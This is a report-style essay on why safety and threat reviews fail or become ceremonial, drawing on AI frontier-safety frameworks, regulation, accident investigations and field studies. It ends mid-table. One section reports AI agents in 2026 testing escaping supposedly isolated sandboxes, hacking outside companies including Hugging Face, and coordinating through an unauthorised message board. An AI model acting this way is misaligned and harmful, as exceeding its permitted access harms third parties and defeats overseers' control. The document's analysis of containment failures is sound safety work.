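Both ratings put Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they divide the frameworks into the same four parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anything outside those categories would be missing from both. Neither rating estimates a review's sensitivity.

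The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's reason is that if careful companies stop while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace. This argument has some force when a pause would last for months and let a competitor take the lead, but little for the shorter delays that most findings call for. The fictional company's trial of its coding agent started nine days late, and leaving the sandbox open would have been unwise whatever its competitors did.

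### Planning for "the day after"

OpenAI has publicly described its scenario exercises, but only briefly. A spokesperson said in Curi's Axios story of 9 October 2026 that teams discuss and work through a range of possible scenarios in "preparedness exercises". The spokesperson added that the scenarios are "not treated as inevitable" and help the company prepare for different circumstances. Anthropic declined to comment.

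The planning Curi describes is mostly political. Executives expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and many insiders think it will happen within six to twelve months. They assume Democrats would then move quickly to shut AI down, and they want to influence the laws Congress would turn to. The planning includes red teaming for worst cases, so some of it may test safeguards.

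Sean Lawson, who has followed American debates on cybersecurity, argues in *The Day After 2* (2026) that the story repeats a thirty-year-old script. In this script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards, unless the scenario frightens it into acting sooner. Journalists then treat serious people's worry as evidence of the threat. Lawson traces the phrase "the day after" from a 1983 television film about nuclear war to a series of war games at the research organisation RAND. In one of these, published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks. Lawson writes that in the real war with Iran in 2026, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

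Lawson complains that scenarios can serve as marketing, in this case to Congress. He doesn't reject planning, and he accepts that some exercises are more than people "telling each other ghost stories". He is right that rehearsing a disaster is no evidence that it will happen, and the experiments on imagined events show how easily people forget this. His history is less convincing as a forecast, because a mistaken scenario about Iran reveals little about AI agents, which had already broken into real companies' systems by the time he wrote.

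OpenAI's statement, made before Lawson published his criticism, addresses the charge of inevitability but not the charge of marketing. OpenAI could address the second charge without helping attackers by publishing how many exercises it held in a year, how many assumptions turned out to be false or unproven, and how many releases it changed as a result.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules bear on threat reviews:

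| Rules | Date | Who must follow them |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, safety and security chapter | Underlying duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models, if they sign |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Providers of high-risk systems |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million |
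| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large developers, much as in California |

Only the Code of Practice explicitly calls for scenarios. Signatories develop them for each systemic risk they identify, and decide how many to develop and how detailed to make them. They then use the scenarios to model and estimate the risk, and may release the model only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. This requirement probably explains why OpenAI's framework has a similar provision. The AI Office can ask for more information or evaluate a model itself, so it can examine the quality of the scenario work, but it doesn't have to examine every review. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in July 2025, but a company that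 doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk continuously. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also test the system against metrics they have defined in advance. A scenario workshop would help identify risks but could not replace the testing. For many regulated products, an independent body assesses the provider's documents before sale. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as CV-sorting software, providers assess themselves, and an authority might not look at their work until something has gone wrong.

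Article 9 was originally due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The National Law Review reported that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first deadline. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 can use the extra time to test whether their reviews identify any threats.

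California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it every year, but leaves most of its content to them. The framework has to explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors and takes the results into account before deployment. The law doesn't require a scenario review. A company that has promised an annual workshop may well fulfil the promise just by holding it, whatever the participants discover. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

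This arrangement could reward vague promises, because a commitment to "periodic" reviews is almost impossible to break, unlike a commitment to quarterly reviews with two outsiders. SB 53 partly addresses this by also forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requiring companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments. A company that described a cursory review as thorough could be penalized if someone could prove the review was cursory. Employees are the most likely source of such proof, and the law protects those who report serious dangers.

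New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, is similar. It also sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report each year. The office could ask for records of threat reviews and judge how well the reviews were done, but the law takes effect in January 2027, so it is too early to know whether the office will do this.

Company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This makes the laws easier for companies to follow, and probably made them easier to pass. But the laws may also share the frameworks' weaknesses, such as the lack of attention to unknown risks, and companies may end up documenting compliance instead of looking for problems.

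These rules probably wouldn't require the fictional company with the coding agent to hold a review. It builds its agent on another company's model, it earns less than $500 million a year, and writing software is not a listed high-risk use. Many companies that deploy agents are in the same position, so whether they hold good reviews depends mostly on their managers, customers and insurers.

### Embedded assessors as observers

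The most promising recent change is that Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntarily bringing in outside evaluators. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six people from METR now had access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

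These assessors would make good observers at threat reviews because they understand the technology and could ask to see the log when an engineer says that a sandbox is isolated. They could also plant the flaws used to measure a team's sensitivity. An assessor who chose sessions at random, at short notice, would get a better picture than one who attended only the sessions the company suggested.

There is already some evidence that outside scrutiny helps. Preparing transcripts for METR, an outside reviewer, exposed a fourth break-in by Anthropic's models that the company's own search had missed. This is only one case, but it suggests that a team should assemble its evidence for an observer before the session begins.

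Under this arrangement, a company could agree on a scope that leaves out its weakest safeguards, and six people can attend only a small share of the reviews at a large developer. METR also works at both companies, so flaws that its staff tend to overlook could go unnoticed at both. But METR may also be the first to notice that the two companies rely on the same untested assumption. Its agreements would need to let it warn them without revealing either company's secrets, perhaps through an anonymised account.

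## Accident investigations: reviews that were held and did not help

Laws and company policies can ensure that a review takes place, but investigators of several major accidents found that reviews, sometimes many of them, had left the people in charge more confident than the evidence justified. These cases come from aviation, oil drilling and government, where investigators could demand documents and testimony that outsiders rarely get from AI companies.

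### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander studied four such accidents in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017). They call a safety activity probatively blind if it gives people confidence in safety that is out of proportion to what it tells them about real problems. The term describes a particular session rather than a method, so the same type of hazard study can work well in one company and be blind in another.

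Safety work can improve a system, find out how safe it is, or demonstrate its safety to someone else. A threat review usually does the last two together. Rae and Alexander consider this normal and necessary but warn that people can forget that the activity might reveal a danger.

For each accident they listed the safety activities mentioned in the official reports and supporting documents, and then sorted them into five categories. The examples here apply the categories to the coding agent:

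| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| The activity never took place | Nobody tested the sandbox after May |
| It changed beliefs, but people did not act effectively | The team learned that the package server was open and started the trial anyway |
| Nobody meant it to reveal a danger | A poster reminded staff to protect their passwords |
| It had nothing to do with the accident | The team reviewed the office fire alarms |
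| Probative blindness | The team discussed isolation, accepted "the sandbox is isolated", and the agent got out |

Rae and Alexander then compared what the reports said about the activities in the last category, looking for how those activities had failed and what conditions might explain the failures.

### The Boeing 787 battery

In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked at Boston's airport. Nine days later another 787 made an emergency landing after a battery failed in flight. In both cases a short circuit overheated one lithium-ion cell, and the heat spread to neighbouring cells. Nobody was seriously hurt, but the failure could have been catastrophic.

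The battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had considered this possibility. In November 2006 it drove a steel nail through a cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded from the result that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to others or start a fire. Investigators found proper documentation for only one such test. At the usual 95% confidence level, one test without a failure can't rule out a failure rate as high as 95%. The test also used a development version of the battery, below its maximum operating temperature, in a setup that didn't fully match the aircraft.

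Another reason for GS Yuasa's confidence was that more than 14,000 of its similarly designed cells were in service and none had overheated in this way. But that record rules out only failure rates above about one cell in 4,700. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also found that the safety analysis had not adequately justified using industrial battery data to predict what would happen on an aircraft.

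Thales, which designed the system containing the batteries, used GS Yuasa's conclusion in its own risk analysis. Boeing reviewed Thales's analysis, and representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's. Rae and Alexander describe the result as an inverted pyramid. Each organisation could point to the previous one's approval, but none discovered how little evidence supported GS Yuasa's conclusion. Because the reviews were far from independent, they added much less assurance than the same number of independent reviews would have.

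According to Rae and Alexander, the final assessment put the likelihood of a cell venting with smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. The NTSB's chair gave Boeing's figure as one in ten million in 2013. Both incidents occurred within the fleet's first 52,000 hours, which makes even the less extreme figure hard to believe. At one in ten million, the expected number of events in that time is

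λ = 52,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0052,

and the chance of two or more is about λ²/2, or one in 74,000. At one in ten billion, it is about one in 74 billion.

GS Yuasa also CT-scanned every battery for stray debris and wrinkles in the cells, and rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators later found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show either defect, so the low rejection rate was not evidence that the batteries were free of them.

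The coding-agent team could build a similar pyramid. A security report might cite the March test, the project plan might cite the report, and an answer to a customer's questionnaire might rely on the plan. A facilitator who asks for evidence would receive three documents based on one attempt to open a website. She should trace the references back to the test and ask how its conditions differed from those of the planned trial.

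### Australia's home insulation programme

In Australia, a risk assessment left out a danger that officials had been warned about. In February 2009 the federal government announced subsidies for home insulation as part of a stimulus package. Many inexperienced workers entered the industry, and between October 2009 and February 2010 four young installers died. Two were electrocuted while using metal staples to fasten reflective foil.

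Officials met insulation industry representatives on 18 February 2009, with no electricians present. The representatives raised the risk of electrocution from foil insulation and described deaths in New Zealand. The officials did not ask for more information about those deaths afterwards, which Rae and Alexander take as a strong indication that the warning had not changed the officials' beliefs.

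The programme office held a risk workshop on 3 March, hired outside risk consultants, held a second workshop on 23 March, and finished its risk register on 9 April. The register did not include training, competence or workplace safety. Successive drafts of the project plan suggest that the workshops reduced attention to these subjects. Rae and Alexander call this "retrograde probative amnesia".

Nobody at the workshops seems to have felt responsible for knowing about the dangers. The consultants later said they had only been helping the department identify its own risks, while department officials said they had hired the consultants as experts. Officials also assumed that state regulators would deal with workplace safety, and treated the 1 July start date as fixed. One industry representative had the impression from the official chairing the meetings that he should not "rock the boat".

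The original scheme relied on a few large contractors, who would also have handled training. In April the government decided instead to pay householders directly and let them hire small firms, but the programme office did not update the register to reflect this change. Early audits covered fewer than 1% of installations and looked mainly for financial fraud, although the original worries about fraud had included incompetent work. Even after the first death, briefings for the minister discussed electrocution but recommended keeping the foil, which stayed in the programme for several more months.

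A threat review could miss a known danger in the same way. The facilitator at the fictional company comes from another department, so she may assume that the engineers will mention anything serious, while they assume that her scenarios cover it. In the workshops on blood-thinning drugs that Potts and colleagues studied, a known problem dropped out of the analysis because it did not fit the diagram. The facilitator could collect concerns already raised in emails and earlier meetings and compare them with the findings at the end. If the team drops one, somebody should write down why.

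### Explaining away bad results

Sometimes a test detects the problem and people decide the test is wrong. In April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, needed to know whether cement had sealed an oil well. Three laboratory tests had found the cement mixture unstable, but those responsible blamed the tests, and a fourth test was finished only after the cement was in the well. On the rig, the crew lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to see whether it would rise again, a sign of a leak. It rose each time. They attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which pressure from outside squeezed the pipe, and ran another test on a smaller pipe. The pressure there stayed low, so they accepted the seal as sound, even though the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out, killing 11 people.

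Rae and Alexander call this "double dipping", which means repeating a test until it gives a favourable result. Repeating a doubtful test is sensible, but each extra attempt increases the chance of a false pass. If a test wrongly passes a leaking well 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, the well has a 59% chance of passing at least once in four attempts.

Engineers also doubted an unwelcome result before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch. A modelling tool called Crater predicted dangerous damage, but the engineers thought the tool exaggerated and judged the damage acceptable. They were using it far outside the range of impacts for which it had been validated, and the engineer who ran it had used it only twice before. They were unsure of their judgment and asked for images of the wing, but nobody passed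 on the request. The analysis that reached the mission's managers left out most of this uncertainty. *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

Before the previous shuttle flight, a report put the probability of foam coming off the same area at 1%. The report left out several known losses and assumed that no foam had come off on flights with no record of a loss. A later review put the probability at about 10%.

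Rae and Alexander identify four mechanisms in the cases:

- Reviewers miss a hazard or misjudge how serious it is, as they did with the 787 battery.
- Reviewers find a problem but attribute it to the test, as the Deepwater Horizon crew did.
- Decision-makers examine bad news more critically than good news. Shuttle managers required engineers to prove that the foam strike was dangerous, instead of asking for proof that it was safe.
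- Doubts get lost when people simplify the results for someone else, as happened during *Columbia*'s last flight.

The coding-agent team has some protection against the third mechanism because it records an unproven assumption as a finding, so nobody has to prove that the sandbox is open. It could partly guard against the second by writing down, before Wednesday's check, which result would count as a failure, and then recording every attempt. If the engineer thinks a failed check was faulty, he should have to show what was wrong with it before repeating it.

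### Seven conditions and the Nimrod safety case

Rae and Alexander also suggest seven conditions that lead to probative blindness:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| People already believe strongly that the system is safe | The shuttle programme had completed 111 successful missions before *Columbia*'s last |
| Attention shifts from safety to compliance | A generic decision tree led managers to skip another available test of the Deepwater Horizon cement |
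| Success means not finding problems | Analysts used probabilities to demonstrate that the 787 battery complied with the rules |
| People want certainty and closure | Officials assured the Australian minister that they had a "comprehensive risk assessment" |
| The reviewers lack skills, staff or information | The engineer who ran Crater had little experience with it |
| Safety work is separate from design or operations | GS Yuasa knew batteries well but had limited knowledge of aircraft |
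| It is hard to act on a problem | Australian officials treated the start date as fixed |

Rae and Alexander present these as cautious hypotheses. Their explanation for the last condition seems particularly plausible. People who have no time or money to fix a new problem may still work diligently on a review, but they put their effort into supporting what everyone already believes.

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Britain's Ministry of Defence commissioned one for the Nimrod, a military aircraft that had by then been flying for more than 30 years. In September 2006, about a year and a half after the safety case was completed, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot pipe. The safety case had covered that part of the aircraft but misjudged the danger. Charles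 Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case could have prevented the loss. He also reported that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified when it presented the work as finished.

Rae and Alexander quote Haddon-Cave's finding that the people who produced the safety case "embarked on the process believing the Nimrod type was safe". The exercise then became a way of documenting that belief. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". Rae and Alexander object that renaming a common practice would cause confusion, though they agree that language and intent matter. A new name would probably have changed little at the fictional company, where the decision depended more on the head of engineering's promise not to start the trial while a question remained open.

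### Exercises that found the danger

Some reviews are useless for reasons other than probative blindness. In July 2004, American emergency officials spent five days on an exercise about Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans. They expected the water to come over the levees and strand many people. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city and killed more than a thousand people across the region. Follow-up work on Pam had been delayed, partly for lack of money, and officials still had no adequate plan for evacuating people without cars.

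In October 2016 more than 900 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British exercise about an influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic, and singled out social care as a weakness. Much of the follow-up was incomplete when Covid-19 arrived in 2020, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

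Both exercises had some use. Louisiana officials used parts of the unfinished Pam plans during Katrina, and legislation drafted after Cygnus became a basis for Britain's emergency coronavirus law. Cygnus failed to test whether the country could stop a different virus from spreading, because its scenario began with influenza already widespread. But the main failure in both cases came after the exercise, and better questions during it would not have provided evacuation buses or more care staff.

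Pam and Cygnus would rate highly if judged only by their findings. A company also needs to know how many of its reviews' findings led to completed repairs, and how long the repairs took. Acting on findings should be easier for the coding agent than for a national government, since one manager can postpone the trial and three employees can complete the checks within days.

### AI models that reached real systems during tests

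In 2026, AI models under test took unauthorised actions on real outside systems in several incidents. Most of the companies' accounts involve the same false critical assumption, that the test environment was isolated from the internet.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of its four incidents. All four took place in exercises built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic found the earliest, from January, last. Its August list of the defences it had needed included a process for verifying that a sandbox is sealed. This suggests that no adequate process existed, which would put the failure in Rae and Alexander's first category, an activity that never took place. A threat review might have exposed the gap, but probably only if both companies had attended, because the open connection resulted from a misunderstanding between them. In separate sessions, each could have said the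 other was responsible, as the Australian department and its consultants did.

To improve its security that spring, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. By Anthropic's account, this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. One reason may be that an exercise with only fictional targets can look low-risk, as Anthropic observed in July. Organisations often begin a security review by listing their valuable systems, and they could easily leave out a test environment with no customer data.

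Anthropic's pre-release audits of model behaviour are the closest match to probative blindness at the company. Anthropic says they gave no warning that the misbehaviour could be this severe. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. The match is only partial, because Anthropic had already reported milder forms of the same behaviour.

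Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and said that the models believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence with bias and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said they believed. Other teams reading an anonymised incident based on the July account would have learned to check their network settings but not to question the model's judgement. A threat library should therefore date each account and update it after later investigations.

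At OpenAI, people saw parts of the problem and took some action. Much like the fictional company's sandboxes, OpenAI's could be cut off from the internet but still use an internal package server that had internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence of events. In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, made repairs and later rebuilt the server. Cybersecurity tests then resumed, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again. The leaders of the July response had not known about the message board or understood how important the agents' communication was.

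OpenAI had another opportunity to stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until about a week later.

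The decision in June and the repairs in July look more like probative blindness than anything at Anthropic does, because people examined evidence of a problem and the tests still went ahead. But they were responding to particular faults under time pressure, and nobody appears to have walked through a scenario. OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the events, but Forlini reports that it limited their analysis to 7–13 July. This covers most of the attack on Hugging Face but not the observations in May, the alert in June or the start of the security response on 5 July. Those earlier events would be the best evidence of how OpenAI reviews its own assumptions.

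Meta's incident resembled Anthropic's. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold quotes a spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company. Fortune (2026) also reported that Irregular had inadvertently given the model internet access. Irregular was Anthropic's partner too, so both competing developers were exposed to its mistakes. If each had reviewed its own systems and assumed that Irregular's test environment was isolated, both reviews could have found no problems.

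Google's Gemini also hacked three companies during testing (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). This happened in May during an evaluation by an AI security firm, and Google learned of it at the end of July (The Irish Times, 2026, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*). Google did not think the incidents required public disclosure.

No published account appears to say that any of these companies reviewed the isolation assumption step by step before testing began. The closest account comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which deliberately allowed internet access. In July 2026, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, some directed at real people. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, but "did not revisit that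 judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable. The original judgement may have been sound. An organisation could avoid this problem by recording which model each judgement covers and reviewing it before testing a more capable one.

There is no sign that the companies held a threat review on the assumption that failed, so the incidents are weak evidence about how well such reviews work. They are better evidence that the assumption deserves a review. Even a good review might not have prevented OpenAI's incident, because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws that reviewers could have missed when checking the permitted connections. But the reviewers could have asked who would notice if the isolation failed, and how soon. At AISI, general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the test runs within about an hour of the alert.

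### What failed cases can and cannot show

Rae and Alexander chose accidents in which beliefs about safety had played a significant part. This is a reasonable way to find examples of probative blindness, but not to estimate how common it is. Suppose 1,000 projects each contain one serious hazard, and reviews catch 950 of them. If the other 50 all cause accidents, a researcher who reads only accident reports will see 50 reviews, all of which failed. Boeing's reviewers presumably found other faults that engineers then fixed, but those faults didn't cause accidents and so have no accident reports.

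The same problem affects the seven conditions. Rae and Alexander say that such conditions prevail in many, perhaps most, organisations that work with safety-critical systems. If 70% of organisations have a particular condition, there is a 24% chance that four chosen at random will all have it. Finding it in four accidents is therefore little evidence that it causes them. Rae and Alexander acknowledge this kind of limit in saying they did not compare large projects with small ones.

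Hindsight is another difficulty, because investigators already know which warning mattered, whereas Australian officials heard about foil along with many other concerns. Rae and Alexander acknowledge that their four mechanisms are visible only in hindsight. They also take the accident reports' causal explanations at face value, so any hindsight bias in those reports carries over into their study.

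Rae and Alexander infer what people believed from what they did, assuming that people acted reasonably on their beliefs. This leaves little room for the possibility that someone understood the danger and took the chance. They concede that some passages in the official report on *Columbia* support that interpretation, although they found no direct evidence for it. The distinction matters because a better review can help a manager who doesn't know about a risk, but will do little if the manager has already decided to accept it.

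Their test for blindness also has a weakness. They look for activities that left decision-makers' beliefs unchanged, but a thorough review of a safe system can also leave beliefs unchanged. In their four cases, the accident showed that the beliefs were wrong. Without an accident, a researcher needs another way to tell a blind review from a sound one, such as the planted flaws used to test peer reviewers.

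The 787 battery case is enough to show that approval by several competent organisations doesn't guarantee that anyone has adequately tested a critical assumption. To learn which conditions cause reviewers to miss serious problems, researchers would need records of reviews from both successful and failed projects. They could remove the outcomes from the records and ask independent experts to judge how thoroughly the reviewers had tested their assumptions. If the suspected conditions do cause reviewers to miss problems, reviews held under them should receive lower ratings, and reviewers in the low-rated reviews should more often turn out to have missed something serious. AI developers could supply some of the records, because they run many evaluations and keep detailed logs of what their models did afterwards.

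## Field studies of organisations: signs that a review programme has become ceremonial

Accident investigators mostly see reviews that came before a disaster. Other researchers have watched safety staff at work, interviewed them and read their files in organisations where nothing had gone badly wrong. Their studies give a better idea of what an ordinary review achieves, though most cover factories, ships and building sites, and few cover AI companies.

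### Why organisations keep reviews that find nothing

A review that never finds anything can still benefit the organisation that holds it. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organisations adopt formal structures because society expects them to. These structures bring legitimacy, resources and better prospects of survival, whether or not they improve the work. Since rules that please outsiders can interfere with the work, organisations "decouple" the two, keeping the structure for show while people work in their own way. They also avoid looking too closely at results. For example, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and schools produce students rather than learning. Similarly, a company can promise its customers that it reviews every deployment much more easily than it can promise to find the flaws.

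A review programme can become ceremonial even when the facilitator is sincere, the team answers honestly, and the customer is satisfied with the report. A manager who looks only for dishonesty will therefore miss most ceremonial programmes.

In the 1990s, the British accounting scholar Michael Power made a related argument about auditing. Auditors can't watch all of an organisation's work, so they check its system of controls, and the organisation learns to produce records they can check. An auditor could confirm in a minute that somebody had signed a form about the coding agent's sandbox. Testing every connection from inside the sandbox would take an engineer much longer, and the auditor may not be able to judge the result.

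In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody knew how to handle. He called these plans "fantasy documents". Before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the oil industry had plans for cleaning up a very large spill off Alaska, but the response fell far short of them. Clarke noticed that planners make such documents plausible by treating the disaster as a bigger version of something familiar. An AI company could make the same mistake if it planned for an escaped agent as it would for a server failure, by switching the machine off and restoring a backup. This might not stop the agent, which could already be using stolen passwords on computers the company doesn't control.

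*Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (2022) introduces the term "enabling device" for a plan or risk assessment that lets work begin, for instance by satisfying a contract. The document may do this even when it has little connection with the real danger. If a customer's contract requires a completed threat review before the coding agent's trial, everyone who wants the trial to start on schedule will want the review finished in time.

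Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish what an organisation does in the name of safety from whether people actually avoid injury. They argue that the first, "safety work", is primarily a performance and only partly meant to prevent harm. They identify four kinds of safety work, all of which appear in the coding-agent review. The team's work is social when it affirms that containment matters, demonstrated when it sends the customer a summary, and administrative when it updates the risk register. The engineer does the fourth kind, physical safety work, by restricting the package server, which is the only one of these steps that changes what the agent can reach.

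The blog post *Smoke screen safety* objects that this division limits what safety can mean, because safety is about helping people tackle risk. The objection has some merit, since a trial becomes safer when an engineer learns that he may stop a run, even though nothing physical has changed. The division is still useful for asking which kind of work takes up most of a programme's time.

*Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, gives three reasons why organisations do safety work that has little direct effect. They want to demonstrate safety to outsiders, to show themselves that they care, and to keep a management system running. Rae's example of the second reason is the "safety moment", a short statement about safety at the start of a meeting. He said he had never met anyone who seriously believed that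 it made people safer. He thinks organisations hold safety moments because the rest of the meeting often involves compromising on safety, and people want at least five minutes in which it comes first.

### What safety staff and auditors spend their time on

Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, observed safety professionals and found that they concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social safety work. They had difficulty getting physical changes made, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. Many could not say what a particular task was meant to achieve. An ethnography can't show how common this is, but it suggests that the facilitator of a threat review could ask what should be different after the session.

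Auditors also tend to concentrate on paperwork. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, searched 44 reports on major accidents for statements about what audits could have done but did not. They found nine kinds of failure in four groups:

- auditors misjudged how serious a threat was
- they did too little about known problems that were getting worse
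- people were confused about the purpose and scope of the audit
- auditors neglected critical hazards, often because they were looking at paperwork instead of operations

The last group includes "failing silently", in which auditors miss a threat while praising the organisation. These are investigators' opinions about what might have helped, so they have the same hindsight problems as other accident research.

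The same three researchers avoided part of that problem in *Audit masquerade* by examining what auditors had asked organisations to correct. According to The Safety of Work, a podcast that interviewed Hutchinson, they analysed 327 corrective actions and found only a weak connection with physical safety. Asked whether audits improve safety, Hutchinson answered, "Possibly, but it depends." The answer is reasonable because correcting a document can prevent harm if someone relies on it, as the engineer on night duty relies on the instructions for stopping a run.

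After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, an independent panel concluded that auditors had mainly checked that the required management systems were in place. The panel saw no sign that BP had used audits to find out whether the systems worked. Britain's safety regulator reached a similar conclusion about the Buncefield fuel depot, where a huge fire broke out later that year. Allford quotes both findings in *The process safety audit* (2014) and adds criticisms that Verna Blewett and Valerie O'Keeffe made of Australian audits in 2011. They objected to paperwork for its own sake, to the scoring of audits, and to auditors who lacked independence or competence.

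In Norwegian shipping and fish farming, many companies buy ready-made safety management systems that are sure to satisfy an auditor but include procedures that don't suit their vessels. Some captains do the paperwork themselves so that their crews can concentrate on the ship, but the records then contain little information about how the crews work. An AI company that bought a standard set of threat scenarios with model answers would have the same problem.

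People also hide problems when they are punished for reporting them. Provan and Rae describe field workers who said they reported only what they couldn't hide, such as broken equipment that engineers would notice anyway. *Culture follows structure*, an article from HSSIB, the body that investigates safety in England's health service, calls this kind of silence "a rational adaptation to the environment". If that is right, a facilitator who tells a team to be more open will achieve little while people who delay launches are passed over for promotion.

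It is harder to show that weak audits lead to more deaths. A 2015 New Zealand law requires company directors to verify their organisations' safety, and many use audits to do so. Wassenaar (2024), in *Twice as likely to die*, reports that New Zealand's workers were still about twice as likely as Australia's to die at work between 2016 and 2022. But in her figures, New Zealand's death rate fell from 23.9 to 17.8 per million over that period, while Australia's hardly changed. Death rates also depend on how many people do dangerous jobs, so the comparison doesn't establish whether auditing worked.

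Rae is an author of most of the studies in this section and of the earlier one on probative blindness, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. But the investigators of Texas City and Buncefield reached similar conclusions about audits without him.

### Evidence from AI ethics staff and a hiring law

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, comes closest to a field study of AI reviews. They interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies, and concluded that policies, practices and outcomes were, in Meyer and Rowan's term, decoupled. The staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and found it hard to express ethics in the numbers managers used. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from people they relied on, and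 those who raised problems took a personal risk.

The interviews took place before companies widely used agents, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. The point about reorganisations still matters for threat reviews, because every finding needs an owner. If the coding-agent company moves its security engineer to another product on Wednesday, Thursday's test of the alarm may not happen.

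Letting organisations decide for themselves whether they need a review can leave outsiders unable to tell which ones don't need it and which are avoiding it. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to job applicants from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers make that judgement themselves.

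The city's own checks were also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Bias audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, which is much simpler than tracing how an agent might escape, but threat reviews can have the same problem of scope. A company could have an excellent review for "high-risk" deployments and let each team decide whether its own deployment is high-risk.

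### Nine signs and how to check them

No study seems to have tested whether particular signs can identify a ceremonial review programme. The signs below are inferences from the field studies and from evidence in other fields. Each can also appear in a good programme, so a manager should carry out the check before drawing a conclusion.

| Sign | Supporting evidence | Innocent explanation | Check |
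|---|---|---|---|
| No review has changed a decision | Provan and colleagues found that managers' objectives took priority over safety advice | Teams fix problems before the session | Ask what each team changed while preparing, and look for the change in the system |
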